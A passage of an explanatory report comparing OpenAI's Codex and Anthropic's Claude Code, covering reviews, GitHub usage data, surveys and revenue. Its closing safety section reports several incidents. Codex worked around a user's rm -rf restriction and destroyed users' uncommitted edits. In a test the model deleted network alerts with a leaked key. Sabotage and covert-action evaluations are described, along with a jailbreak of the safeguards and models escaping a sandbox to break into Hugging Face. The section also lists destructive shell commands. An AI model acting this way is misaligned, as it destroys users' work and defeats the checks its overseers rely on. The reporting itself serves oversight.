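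Developers agreed more about design. Shumer, despite his enthusiasm for Codex, thought Opus was better at user interfaces and Google's Gemini 3 Pro was better still at visual styling. French-Owen wrote nearly all his code with Codex but returned to Opus when the look of a web page mattered. OpenAI used two landing pages to show its progress, but it compared them only with its previous model's work. Naidu's redesign is a partial exception, though he praised Codex for finishing without errors and did not mention how the result looked.

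There is less evidence on writing and office work, since most of these reviewers were programmers. Every still preferred Claude for writing, but its reviewers had not had time to test the new Codex model's prose. Lennx found Codex less capable than Claude at tasks around the code, such as running servers and searching the web. That matches Lambert's experience with older Codex models, which regularly failed at tasks as basic as creating a branch. He found GPT-5.3-Codex so much better at such tasks that he called it more "Claude-like", which he meant as a great compliment.

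### One agent plans, the other builds

Many people who paid for both products used them together. Austin Wallace, whom Mowshowitz quoted, had Claude write the first plan. Codex then criticized and improved it and wrote the code, and Claude checked and polished the result. Klaassen and French-Owen divided the work similarly. "Opus is where I start, but Codex writes all my code," French-Owen wrote. He added that he would probably choose Codex if he could afford only one.

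In the line-counting example, the developer might ask Claude to plan an option that also counts words. In a good plan, Claude would note that the new option and the apostrophe fix affect the same line, and would list the tests to run. Codex could read the plan from a file in the repository, write the code and run the tests. Claude, or a fresh Codex thread, would then compare the diff with the plan. Because the plan is a file, neither agent needs to see the other's conversation.

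French-Owen also valued such files because they keep details that can otherwise get lost on a long job. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so the harness has to summarize earlier parts of a long conversation to make room. A plan saved to disk stays intact, and a new agent can pick up the next step from it. He had automated most of the process with custom skills. One sent the finished work to GitHub, waited for the automated tests, collected the bugs that Codex and Cursor had reported, had an agent check and fix them, and repeated these steps until none remained.

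Running two agents this way requires extra setup as well as a second subscription. French-Owen, for example, had to link folders by hand so that both agents could find the same skills. Someone with a small project and an agent that already works has little reason to add another.

The habit continued after the February models. Every's *GPT-5.5*, a review of the OpenAI model of that name released later in the spring, reports that the model scored as high as 62.5 on Every's own engineering test, while Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored in the low 30s. GPT-5.5 did best when it carried out a plan that Opus 4.7 had written, which the reviewers found "curious".

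### Habit, early access and the harness

These people are not a random sample of programmers. Mowshowitz heard from those who cared enough to post. Every and Shumer had early access, which companies tend to give to people with an audience. Shumer also praised how well several copies of the model worked together in AgentRelay's software, and disclosed that he had recently invested in the company. French-Owen used to work at OpenAI, which might have made him generous to Codex, although he was blunt about its slowness and had almost no complaints about Claude Code's harness.

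Habit probably matters more than any of this. Lambert had used Claude Code extensively for months and had only dabbled with Codex. Some of the babysitting he complained of may have been the ordinary trouble of learning what another tool needs to be told. Jozefiak is a clearer case. He concluded that Codex was better at improving agents and Claude Code better at running them, and one of his reasons was that Claude Code "knows my system". It did so because he had built the system on Claude Code, with its instruction files, skills and memory, and Codex never had the chance to run an assistant designed for it. (The "2 months" in his title is roughly the age of that project. The comparison itself lasted two weeks.)

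Developers also used "Codex" to mean different things in these comparisons, so much of the praise for it in February was not about the desktop app, which a million people had just downloaded. French-Owen was referring to the model when he said Codex wrote fewer bugs, but mostly to the harness when he said it was slow. He had tried the app and liked it, but still did most of his work in a terminal. Shumer was so focused on the model that he did not review the app.

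The harness and the model are hard to separate, even in principle. OpenAI confirmed that it trained its Codex models inside the Codex harness, so the two suit each other. Mowshowitz thought this made sense in the short term but would make it harder to mix tools from different companies.

Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning level from high to medium so that it would respond faster. Users disliked the results and blamed the model rather than the setting, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #8*. Maio, in *Codex Got Better because Claude Code Got Weird*, dates the change to 4 March, the day before OpenAI released GPT-5.4. Some users who found Claude worse than GPT-5.4 may have been using Claude Code with less reasoning than it had used in February.

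The reports are most credible where users agreed on points that went against their own preferences. Klaassen and Lambert both preferred Claude Code but acknowledged that Codex was strong at building features or finding bugs. French-Owen had helped launch a version of Codex but used Claude for planning. Shumer praised Codex highly but used other tools for interface work. Equally confident users disagreed about the tools' speed and how readily they disagreed with the user, and a newcomer could learn more about both from a day's trial than from the reports.

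### GPT-5.4 and Mowshowitz's later reviews

In March, Altman repeated his claim in a stronger form, writing that "all the hardcore builders I know have switched to Codex". Mowshowitz, milder this time, called the growth of Codex impressive for any product, but believed that a graph for Claude Code would look similar but start farther above zero. His post also quoted a news report that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, had told staff to drop "side quests" and concentrate on improving Codex and winning business customers.

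By then OpenAI had replaced GPT-5.3-Codex, the model at the center of the February comparisons. It released GPT-5.4 on 5 March, one month after GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* describes a general model that incorporates its predecessor's coding abilities. Willison (2026), in *Introducing GPT‑5.4*, noted that it beat GPT-5.3-Codex on all the relevant benchmarks.

Mowshowitz considered GPT-5.4 a substantial upgrade that put OpenAI "back in the game". In *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade* he wrote that, over the previous month, he had felt Opus 4.6 dominated OpenAI's earlier models "for all but narrow uses". That sounds harsher than his February verdict, but the two are compatible if programming with agents counts as a narrow use, which is how he had described GPT-5.3-Codex's purpose at the time. For questions that needed more than a quick answer, he now found it useful to ask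 both GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, which he had not felt with GPT-5.2. He still could not speak from experience about programming, because he had not coded anything since GPT-5.4 came out.

He polled his followers, whom he presumed to be biased towards Anthropic. Of those who now chose OpenAI's models for coding, 40% said they had switched because of GPT-5.4. If, as he assumed, nobody had switched away from OpenAI, the number who preferred its models had grown by two-thirds, with 40 new users for every 60 existing ones. This surprised him because the new users could already have used GPT-5.3-Codex. The poll took place within days of the release, so it could not show how many stayed.

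The reports he collected in March disagreed in much the same ways as earlier ones. Conrad Barski found that GPT-5.4 would "smartly infer your intent", while Mark Schröder said it took instructions extremely literally. Baudis's report is more useful than most because he had used GPT-5.4 and Claude about equally for a few days, sometimes simultaneously on the same task. He liked GPT-5.4 better than GPT-5.3-Codex but thought it noticeably worse than Claude at guessing what he wanted and at explaining itself. Shumer now called OpenAI's model the best in the world "by far" but still complained that its taste in interface design was far behind that of Opus 4.6. Altman replied that OpenAI could fix this.

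Lambert's opinion shifted further. He wrote in Interconnects' *GPT 5.4 is a big step for Codex* that he had always given up on OpenAI's earlier agents after several small failures, such as a botched Git operation that he or Claude had to undo. Those failures had stopped. He said GPT-5.4's advantages included better speed, context management and usage limits, and stronger coding at the top end. He gave it long, very specific to-do lists and went to Claude when he wanted more of an opinion. He still typed `claude` into his terminal at the start of the day, for reasons he expected would never appear on a benchmark.

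Anthropic later replaced Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.7, and OpenAI moved to GPT-5.5 and then, in July, to GPT-5.6. The February scores and anecdotes therefore show what developers thought at the time, but are a poor guide to choosing a tool now. In his review of GPT-5.5, Mowshowitz still preferred Anthropic's model for conversation, for times when he was not sure exactly what he wanted, and for "Claude Code shaped things".

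## What surveys, public code and controlled tests show

Programmers who let an agent write code often leave a record of it on GitHub, where anyone can search the public repositories. These records offer a way to estimate how much people use each agent without relying on OpenAI's numbers or anyone's opinion. But Claude Code is a thousand times ahead of Codex in one kind of record and more than a hundred times behind it in another. Surveys of developers are more consistent with one another.

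### Commits signed by Claude Code

A commit is one saved entry in a repository's history, with a message describing the change. Claude Code adds a line to the message naming itself as co-author unless the user turns this off. The repair to the line-counting program might enter the history like this:

```
Fix line count for file names with apostrophes

Co-Authored-By: Claude
```

Anyone can use GitHub's search to count the commits that contain such a line. The script *ai-commit-6month.sh* does this for each week over six months. It also counts commits from agents' own accounts, such as that of GitHub's Copilot agent.

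The best-known estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts of the AI industry. In *Claude Code is the Inflection Point*, O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos (2026) estimated on 5 February that Claude Code was producing 4% of all public commits on GitHub, and they expected it to exceed 20% of daily commits by the end of the year. According to Amplifying's *Claude Code*, the 4% share was double that of a month earlier, and Anthropic has since cited the estimate.

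AI Focus' *damn claude, that’s a lot of commits* (2026) gives the underlying numbers for two weeks almost six months apart:

| Week beginning | Public commits | By Claude Code | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2025 | 27.7 million | 180,000 | 0.7% |
| 16 March 2026 | 57.8 million | 2.6 million | 4.5% |

If the share had kept doubling monthly after early February, it would have been above 10% by mid-March. The two estimates may differ in method, but together they suggest that the winter surge had slowed. At a steady growth rate, reaching 20% by December would have required a share of about 5% in March, so the forecast was still achievable.

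The number of public commits also doubled, and AI Focus suspects that AI tools were partly responsible. Claude Code's signed commits make up only about 8% of the increase. The rest could come from people working faster, new users, automated scripts, or agents that leave no signature.

Many agents probably leave no trace in the commits they help write. AI Focus found that all AI coding tools together accounted for roughly 5% of public commits, which means that Claude Code wrote about nine in ten of the commits attributable to AI. Its share of users was much smaller. *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?* (2026), a January survey by the programming-software company JetBrains, found that 29% of developers used GitHub Copilot at work and 18% used Claude Code. A programmer who accepts Copilot's suggestions and then commits the file is listed as the commit's only author. The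 4% figure is therefore decent evidence that people used Claude Code heavily, but very poor evidence of its lead over other tools.

### Pull requests and the missing half of each count

Codex barely appears in counts of commits. *The Invisible Agent Problem* (2026) reports the results of a census of 180 million repositories, which looked for traces of each agent in both places:

| Agent | Pull requests | Commits |
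|---|---|---|
| Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

The difference comes from how the agents hand over their work. Codex's cloud service opens a pull request, and the project then usually "squashes" it, combining all its commits into a single new one. Any mark on the original commits disappears from the main version, but the pull request remains on GitHub with its label. Claude Code mostly works on the user's own machine and signs each commit there. If the user then opens the pull request, it looks like any other.

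The two columns can't be converted into each other, because a pull request might contain one commit or 50, and a commit might change one line or a thousand. Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* (2026) still adds them together in a June ranking, which lists 104.9 million pieces of public work for Claude Code and 5.1 million for Codex. The Codex figure includes only pull requests. Amplifying warns readers to treat every number as a minimum, because the index leaves out private repositories, and squashing and disabled signatures hide some public work.

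Counts of pull requests alone also depend heavily on the search rule. In October 2025, Willison found 1.9 million Codex pull requests by searching for those with a "codex" label and a mention of chatgpt.com in the description. He found 146,000 for Claude Code by searching for the phrase "Generated with Claude Code". A tracker run by LogicStar shows a similar total for Codex, about 2.08 million, but only 17,009 for Claude Code. LogicStar must have used a much narrower rule for Claude Code, since the total can hardly have shrunk by nearly 90%.

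More recent numbers reverse the order. Between 11 May and 31 October 2026, Amplifying counted an average of 93,703 marked pull requests per weekday from Claude Code and 28,566 from Codex. Amplifying therefore found about 18 times as many Claude Code pull requests on an average weekday as the census found in total. Claude Code grew a great deal in 2026, but no plausible growth explains that difference, so the two counts must rely on different marks.

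Amplifying estimates the Codex figure from the pull requests that the cloud service opens. The desktop app's main attraction was running several agents in worktrees on the user's own computer. When users work this way and open pull requests from the app, the count misses them, however popular the app becomes. Claude Code's lead of about three to one is therefore a lead over Codex's cloud service, not over Codex as a whole.

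In the same data, Codex's pull requests fall by 7.3% at weekends, Copilot's fall by 22%, and Claude Code's rise by 0.9%. Amplifying regards a weekend dip as a sign of business use. That would imply that Claude Code is mainly a hobbyists' tool, which is hard to reconcile with its revenue. The pattern is probably weak evidence about paying customers, because public repositories contain many hobby projects and companies keep most of their code private.

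### Merges, reversals and a fair test

Some of these sources also record what happened to each pull request. LogicStar gives merge rates of 93.4% for Codex, 87.3% for Claude Code and 80.3% for people. It divides merged pull requests by closed ones, because an open one may still be awaiting review. Dividing by all pull requests lowers the rates to 86.6%, 78.0% and 71.6%. Willison's searches, which were broader for Claude Code, gave 84.2% for both agents.

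Codex's design partly explains its high merge rate. Users of the cloud service see the finished change before deciding whether to open a pull request, so the worst attempts are never counted. Merge rates also depend on who uses an agent and for what, since someone working alone can merge everything without reading it.

Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026) dealt with one of these problems by separating pull requests according to the type of task. They analysed 7,156 pull requests from Codex, Claude Code, Copilot, Devin and Cursor, and found that the type of task affected acceptance more than the choice of agent did. To see why this matters, suppose that maintainers accept 90% of changes to documentation and 60% of new features, whichever agent wrote them:

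| | Documentation | New features | Accepted overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80 requests, 72 accepted | 20 requests, 12 accepted | 84% |
| Agent B | 20 requests, 18 accepted | 80 requests, 48 accepted | 66% |

Agent A appears 18 points better, although the two agents are equally good at both jobs. A modest difference in the mix of tasks could produce the entire gap between Codex and Claude Code in LogicStar's data, which is only six to nine points. Pinna and colleagues published in February 2026, so the pull requests they studied came from older models than the two developers were comparing that month.

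A merged pull request may also contain a bug that surfaces later, so Greptile's *april 2026 update* (2026) counts how often a project reverted, or undid, a pull request after merging it. Greptile, which sells an automated code reviewer, tries to include only pull requests that an agent wrote from start to finish.

| Author | Merged pull requests | Reverted per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 25,948 | 1.19 |
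| Claude | 198,969 | 1.80 |
| People | 674,880 | 2.72 |

Codex's rate works out at about 31 reversals in total. At Claude's rate there would have been about 47, and luck alone would not often produce a difference of that size. This fits the reports from developers such as French-Owen that Codex wrote fewer bugs. But teams may give agents easier jobs than they give people, and may give Codex different jobs from Claude. Projects can also fix a bad change with a new pull request instead of reverting it, and these repairs are not in the table. (Greptile also measured how much code people rewrote within seven days of merging it. Codex had the lowest share of any agent, at 5.7%.)

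Public records also support Codex's reputation as a code reviewer, at least in terms of use. Star History's *The State of Coding AI on GitHub* (2026) counted the reviews that bots posted on pull requests between 9 February and 10 March, almost exactly the month after the app's first week. Codex posted 47,694, Claude 12,002, and the specialist product CodeRabbit 179,965. Anthropic released its review service only in March, so Claude had little time to appear in this count, which also excludes reviews that developers ran privately in a terminal.

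In all of these comparisons, users chose which tasks to give each agent. In a fair test, a researcher would give both agents the same real tasks several times, in identical copies of the repository, and have reviewers judge the diffs without knowing which agent wrote them. Using the same tasks would keep users' choices from skewing the results. The benchmark scores that the companies published in February come closest to this design, but each company ran its own tests in a harness it chose. For February's models, the evidence from public code modestly favours Codex on reliability, but it doesn't show how much of the difference came from users' choice of tasks.

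### What developers told the survey companies

Surveys can cover private and commercial work that doesn't appear in public code. Two JetBrains surveys are the most useful for tracking the effect of the February launch, because one came just before it and the other a few months after.

In the January survey, JetBrains asked more than 10,000 professional developers about the tools they used at work. It recruited most of them through Instagram advertisements, and in China through the question-and-answer site Zhihu. The advertisements did not mention AI, to avoid attracting enthusiasts or sceptics. JetBrains then set quotas by region and weighted the answers by region, coding experience and familiarity with its own products. For its *AI Coding Agents* (2026), JetBrains surveyed more than 15,000 developers between May and July.

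| Used at work | January 2026 | May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 18% | 39% |
| GitHub Copilot | 29% | 21% |
| Codex | 3% | 16% |
| Cursor | 18% | 12% |

Codex use grew about fivefold, while Claude Code use roughly doubled. But more developers took up Claude Code than Codex in those months, a gain of 21 percentage points compared with 13, even though Altman was writing at the time that the best engineers were switching to Codex.

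The table also suggests that the Codex app did not draw its users mainly from Claude Code, whose share rose too. Copilot and Cursor lost 14 points between them, while Codex and Claude Code together gained 34, so many developers must have added a tool without giving one up. Some developers certainly moved from Claude Code to Codex, but more took up Claude Code than left it for Codex.

JetBrains also asked respondents whether they had heard of Codex. In January, 27% had, and by the summer 65% had. Among those who knew of it, the share using it at work rose from about 11% to 25%. The two increases contributed about equally to the fivefold growth in use at work. The Super Bowl advertisement and the press coverage may explain much of the rise in awareness. They are less likely to explain the higher rate of use among those who knew of Codex, since people who had only just heard of it would, if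 anything, be less inclined to use it at work than those who had followed it for months. Better models and free access are more plausible explanations for that increase.

JetBrains weighted the later survey by two more factors, employment status and programming language. This could explain some of the change, but it seems unlikely to account for a rise from 3% to 16%. JetBrains sells its own AI assistants and builds both Codex and Claude into its editors, so it has no obvious reason to favor one over the other.

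These results also allow a rough check on OpenAI's numbers. In June the company's figures implied that about 4 million Codex users were developers. If those were 16% of professional developers, the worldwide total would be 25 million, which is plausible. The comparison is loose because OpenAI's total includes students and hobbyists, but nothing in JetBrains' survey suggests that OpenAI was inflating its count. By the same arithmetic, nearly 10 million professionals were using Claude Code.

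Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed a smaller group of 1,100 people in late April. The text of its article *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 61% had used Copilot in the last six months, 51% Claude Code and 20% Codex. A description attached to the article's chart gives the shares for the past year as 41% for Copilot, 26% for Claude Code and 22% for Codex. The two sets cannot both be right for the same people, since anyone who used Claude Code in the past six months also used it in the past year. The higher figure for Claude Code fits better with the rest of the article, which reports that half of the full-stack developers who work with a single agent use it. Codex's share is about the same in both sets.

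In that survey, taken three months after OpenAI launched the Codex app as a command center for agents, 69% of people using agents worked with a single one, and only 16% ran several that overlapped or coordinated. Those who used several agents every day most often used Claude Code (70%).

Stack Overflow's annual survey had 30,903 responses from 169 countries (*Developer Survey 2026*, 2026). *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), which the company published in October, lists Claude Code (66%) and Copilot (59%) as the agents of choice, which presumably puts Codex below 59%. The 66% probably has a different base from JetBrains' much lower 39%. Two-thirds of the AI users in Stack Overflow's survey used coding agents. If the 66% refers to that group, Claude Code's share of all AI users was about 44%.

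In the same survey, Anthropic and OpenAI were "neck and neck" as model suppliers, and slightly more people wanted to keep using Anthropic's models. OpenAI can be level with Anthropic while Codex trails Claude Code because programmers also use OpenAI's models through ChatGPT and other companies' tools. Our World in Data cautions that the respondents are not a random sample, because frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey. People who now take their questions to an agent may visit less often, so the survey may miss some of the heaviest users of both products.

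Gergely Orosz's newsletter, The Pragmatic Engineer, asked its subscribers the clearest question about preference: "What AI tools do you love using the most, and why?" It had first asked them "What AI tools do you use for coding-related work?" *AI Tooling for Software Engineers in 2026* (2026) reports on 906 responses. Claude Code was the most used tool, and 46% named it as one they loved, compared with 19% for Cursor and 9% for Copilot. At the smallest companies, 75% used Claude Code. Codex was also more common at small companies than at large ones.

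Asking which tools people love favors those that are already popular, because people rarely love a tool they haven't tried. The subscribers are also experienced, with a median of 11 to 15 years in the profession, and the survey opened before GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6 came out. It gives a good picture of the market Codex was entering. Most respondents used two to four AI tools, so one product can gain users without another losing them.

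A smaller poll by Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, gives much the same ratio of Claude Code to Codex use as the JetBrains survey. IT Brew's *The most popular AI coding tools right now* reports that 39% of the poll's 636 respondents used Claude Code and 20% used Codex. The surveys differ in their samples and questions, and Claude Code's share ranges from 39% to 66% in those that came after the launch. But it was ahead of Codex in all of them, by roughly two or two and a half to one where the figures for both are credible.

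### Revenue and the rate of growth

Claude Code's annualized revenue was $1 billion in November 2025. By February 2026 it had reached about $2.5 billion, according to a Bloomberg report that Amplifying cites. That was about $500 million more than Cursor's. Anthropic said the same month that business subscriptions to Claude Code had quadrupled since the start of the year.

During the weeks when Codex doubled its users, Claude Code was earning two and a half times as much as it had three months earlier. Later figures cover the whole of Anthropic, whose run rate passed $47 billion in May. If Claude Code had kept its February share of between 13% and 19%, its own run rate would have been $6 billion to $9 billion by then. This is only an illustration, since the share could easily have risen or fallen.

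A product can have more users and still earn less, because the price of a subscription varies so much. Take two invented products:

| Monthly price | Users of product A | Users of product B |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 600 | 0 |
| $20 | 380 | 300 |
| $100 | 0 | 100 |
| $200 | 20 | 100 |
| **Total users** | 1,000 | 500 |
| **Monthly revenue** | $11,600 | $36,000 |

Product A has twice as many users as product B but about a third of the revenue. Codex resembled product A in some respects, with its free and $8 plans, while Claude Code was closer to product B, with no free plan and tighter limits. Large companies that pay per token widen the gap, since one of them can bring in as much revenue as thousands of subscribers.

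Codex's revenue is also hard to define because ChatGPT subscribers pay for a bundle that includes the chatbot. Someone who pays $20 for ChatGPT Plus, talks to the chatbot every day and runs Codex twice a month is a Codex user, but would probably have subscribed anyway. Claude subscriptions have the same problem, though it is less severe if more of those customers came for the coding agent. User counts don't isolate the coding agent's revenue either, since they only measure how many people tried it.

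O'Laughlin and colleagues forecast in February that Anthropic would outgrow OpenAI, and estimated that it was already adding more revenue each month. They based the forecast largely on how much computing power each company would have, using a financial model that they sell. They also thought a shortage of computing power would hold Anthropic back.

TickerTrends, which sells investors estimates based on online activity, put four-week growth in August at 20.8% for Codex and 5.2% for Claude Code. The same absolute increase produces a higher percentage for a smaller product, and the August figures also follow the merger of the Codex app into ChatGPT.

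Still, at those growth rates, Codex would catch up with Claude Code in roughly 25 weeks, starting from Claude Code's lead of about 2.4 to one in JetBrains' summer survey. The rates would have to hold for that whole period, and Codex's growth had already slowed sharply once, between April and June.

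## Permissions, destructive commands and the safety dispute

Codex and Claude Code also differed in how much an agent could do without asking its user. In February the Codex app relied mainly on a sandbox, in which the operating system restricts the files and networks an agent can reach. Claude Code relied more on asking the user.

### What a Codex agent could do by default

At launch, OpenAI wrote that an agent could edit files in the folder or branch where it was working and use cached web search, which draws on stored results instead of live pages. The agent had to ask before running commands that needed elevated permissions, such as network access.

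In the line-counting example, the agent could change the call to `wc` and run the project's tests without interrupting the programmer. If the tests needed a library from the internet, the download would fail inside the sandbox, and the programmer could approve running the command outside it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes such commands as having full access. An installer approved this way could reach files outside the project even if it needed only the network.

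Teams could write rules that let certain commands run automatically with elevated permissions. A rule for the library installer would save a click on each install, but it would also let the agent install a malicious library without approval.

OpenAI blocked the network by default mainly because of prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a web page or file and the model mistakes it for instructions. An agent without network access is less likely to read such text and has more trouble sending private data to whoever wrote it. The cloud service originally had no network access during a task. Users told OpenAI they understood the risks and wanted to decide for themselves, so the company let them choose, for each project, which sites an agent could visit.

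On macOS, the sandbox uses the built-in Seatbelt feature. On Windows, OpenAI offered its own sandbox or the Linux sandbox running inside Windows, which fits Embiricos's explanation of why the Windows app took longer.

Mowshowitz thought it odd but wise that OpenAI restricted Codex more than Anthropic restricted Claude Code. He wrongly described the default as an isolated computer in the cloud "even when it is used locally". A local agent works on the user's own machine and real files, so the user has more to lose than with a cloud agent.

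### Claude Code's prompts and automatic mode

Until March, Claude Code users mostly either approved every file change and terminal command or skipped the permission checks entirely. They could also tell it to stop asking about a particular action. Andy Masley, quoted in Mowshowitz's March round-up, watched a friend at the gym alternate between deadlifts and pressing "Yes and don't ask again".

Frequent approval prompts can make users less careful. Someone who has approved a hundred harmless commands is unlikely to read the next one closely. Skipping them avoids the interruptions but also removes the user's chance to stop a bad command.

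In March Anthropic added an automatic mode as a compromise. A classifier checks each tool call before it runs, allowing safe actions and blocking risky ones. When an action is blocked, Claude has to try another approach, and it eventually asks the user if it cannot find one. Anthropic first offered the mode as a preview to Team plan customers, so individual Max subscribers had to wait.

Mowshowitz would have preferred Claude to ask sooner. He liked that it would now ask only when something had been flagged, though he expected some people to click yes anyway. Anthropic warned that the mode reduced risk without eliminating it and recommended using it in an isolated environment, but Mowshowitz said he would "totally" run it without a sandbox because he had things to do.

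Anthropic's advice made sense because a classifier and a sandbox catch different mistakes. A classifier can stop an agent from deleting work inside the project folder, where a sandbox lets it edit freely. If the classifier wrongly approves a command, the sandbox still blocks the command's network access. Using both would protect users better than either alone, but would interrupt them more often.

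### Deleting the user's work

Suppose the programmer runs the agent in "Local" mode and improves an error message by hand while the agent repairs the apostrophe bug in the same file. The agent rereads the file, finds a change it did not make, takes it for a mistake and restores the old text. If the programmer had not committed the new message, Git has no copy of it. (A worktree would have prevented this.)

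OpenAI found that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits. So while training GPT-5.3-Codex, it had a simulated user make conflicting edits as the model worked, and rewarded the model for leaving them alone. It also added instructions to the terminal program so that the model would clear up such conflicts with the user before continuing. To check the result, OpenAI built a test of whether a model preserves the user's changes and avoids destructive actions.

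The scores rose across successive models from 66% to 76%, then to 88% with GPT-5.3-Codex, which halved the previous model's failure rate to 12%. Mowshowitz welcomed the improvement but replied that with 12% remaining, "you can't fully rest easy."

The 12% comes from a test of this particular problem, so the risk in an ordinary task is presumably much lower. The risk still accumulates for heavy users. If a programmer encountered ten independent conflicts like those in the test, the chance of at least one destructive action would be 72%. At the earlier score of 76%, it would have been 94%.

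OpenAI also warned that innocent requests such as "clean the folder" could hide dangerous commands. It named four:

| Command | What it can destroy |
|---|---|
| `rm -rf` | A folder and everything in it |
| `git clean -xfd` | Files that Git does not track, including those on the ignore list |
| `git reset --hard` | Uncommitted changes to files that Git tracks |
| `git push --force` | Other people's commits on a shared branch |

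Mowshowitz thought these few commands caused most of the serious trouble and asked why they had no special protection. He suggested making the model stop and consider whether it needed to run one. He acknowledged that a model could get the same effect in other ways, but wrote that it would have to intend to evade the rule.

A month later, Mowshowitz passed on an example of this, a post by a user named Hassan Hayat about Codex running into a restriction on `rm -rf`. According to Mowshowitz, Codex noticed that the user did not want it to delete things this way, but treated the restriction as a technical or "policy" obstacle and worked around it. He called this "a five alarm fire type of incident". The post shows the weakness of a rule that names particular commands, though one post does not show how often this happened.

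### The first model rated "High" for cybersecurity

GPT-5.3-Codex, which the app offered from 5 February, was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. The framework is OpenAI's policy for rating dangerous capabilities and deciding which safeguards each rating requires. A model has High cybersecurity capability if it removes the existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, which it could do by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of serious vulnerabilities.

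OpenAI based the decision on three tests. GPT-5.3-Codex matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, in competition-style hacking puzzles, and its score for breaking into web applications rose from 87% to 90%. It improved most in simulated network attacks, completing 12 of 15 scenarios compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex. A scenario counted as completed if any of 16 attempts succeeded.

In one scenario, the model had to avoid triggering a network's alerts. It triggered too many, found a key that OpenAI had accidentally left exposed in a log, and used the key to delete the alerts. After OpenAI fixed the flaw, the model kept trying similar methods without success.

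OpenAI wrote that passing all three tests was necessary for a High rating but not sufficient. The outside evidence was also mixed. Irregular, a security company, tested a nearly final version of the model, which solved none of the challenges in a harder set of multi-stage attacks. OpenAI chose the High rating because it could not rule out that the model deserved it, and Mowshowitz praised the company for this.

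The rating changed what some Codex users could do. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations and sent some risky requests to a less capable model. People who often did high-risk security work had to verify their identity to keep full access. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, only about 24% of the answers the monitor flagged belonged to the categories it was meant to detect. OpenAI accepted such false alarms to miss fewer real attacks, but they could inconvenience programmers testing the security of their own software.

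In about ten hours, the UK's AI Security Institute also found a single message that could get past the safeguards. On a set of forbidden requests, it succeeded 78% of the time when allowed up to 200 tries.

### Did the release break California's law?

These measures mainly targeted people misusing the model, but the legal dispute concerned misalignment, the risk that the model itself would act against its developer's wishes.

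SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026, requires large AI companies to publish and follow safety frameworks and forbids misleading statements about compliance. Soon after the release, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards that its own framework required. The safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

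OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only when a model had both High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods.

| | Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the safeguards | High cybersecurity capability | High cybersecurity capability together with long-range autonomy |
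| Does GPT-5.3-Codex qualify? | Yes, by OpenAI's own rating | No, because OpenAI judged that it lacked the autonomy |

OpenAI had made the same argument in the system card, where the note on the wording concerns internal deployment, meaning the company's own use of the model. OpenAI also conceded in the card that its internal monitoring checked the model's actions only afterwards and would not be adequate if the framework required safeguards for internal use. That concession leaves OpenAI little defense if the Midas Project's reading is correct.

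Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him. Mowshowitz agreed and thought OpenAI had broken its own framework. He reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had also examined OpenAI's explanations and found them unconvincing. The Midas Project added that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

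OpenAI's reading also leaves open whether the model lacked long-range autonomy, which OpenAI admitted it had no robust test for. It relied on substitutes such as Terminal-Bench and on the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. Mowshowitz replied that if the company could not rule out High autonomy, it had to assume the model had it. OpenAI had applied that principle to cybersecurity in the same document.

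The evidence on autonomy is mixed. OpenAI had just promoted its app for projects that could last weeks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had early access to the model, found that it was still making new findings after tens of hours and more than 50 million tokens. But Irregular reported that the model often gave up or asked for hints, contrary to its instructions, and had to be restarted. A model can also work for a long time and still need help, as it did with the racing game, which took repeated prompts.

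OpenAI also argued that its monitoring suggested the model had little tendency to misbehave. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, likewise found low but not zero rates of covert action. But when Apollo told the model to sabotage another AI system in simple simulated tasks, the model scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo noted that such gains could weaken safety arguments that rely on a model being unable to cause harm. OpenAI's argument about autonomy relies partly on that inability.

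The critics have the better case on the burden of proof. It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke the law, because that depends on how a court would read the framework's wording.

Noam Brown of OpenAI had complained that Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4.6 was too improvised. Mowshowitz agreed, but Calvin asked why the complaint did not apply at least equally to OpenAI's judgment about autonomy.

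Mowshowitz also saw a weakness in SB 53. The law lets California hold a company to its promises, but in his view it punishes OpenAI for making good ones and being honest about not meeting them. He would not have delayed the release by even a day to avoid the possible fines, perhaps in the millions of dollars.

### What regulators and OpenAI did next

In February the California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No regulator appears to have ruled publicly on the allegation since. The state sued OpenAI in November, but over a different event.

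In July, OpenAI models undergoing a hacking test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nolan (2026) reported that experts thought the framework might have required OpenAI to pause development of those models. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, companies must tell the state only about incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

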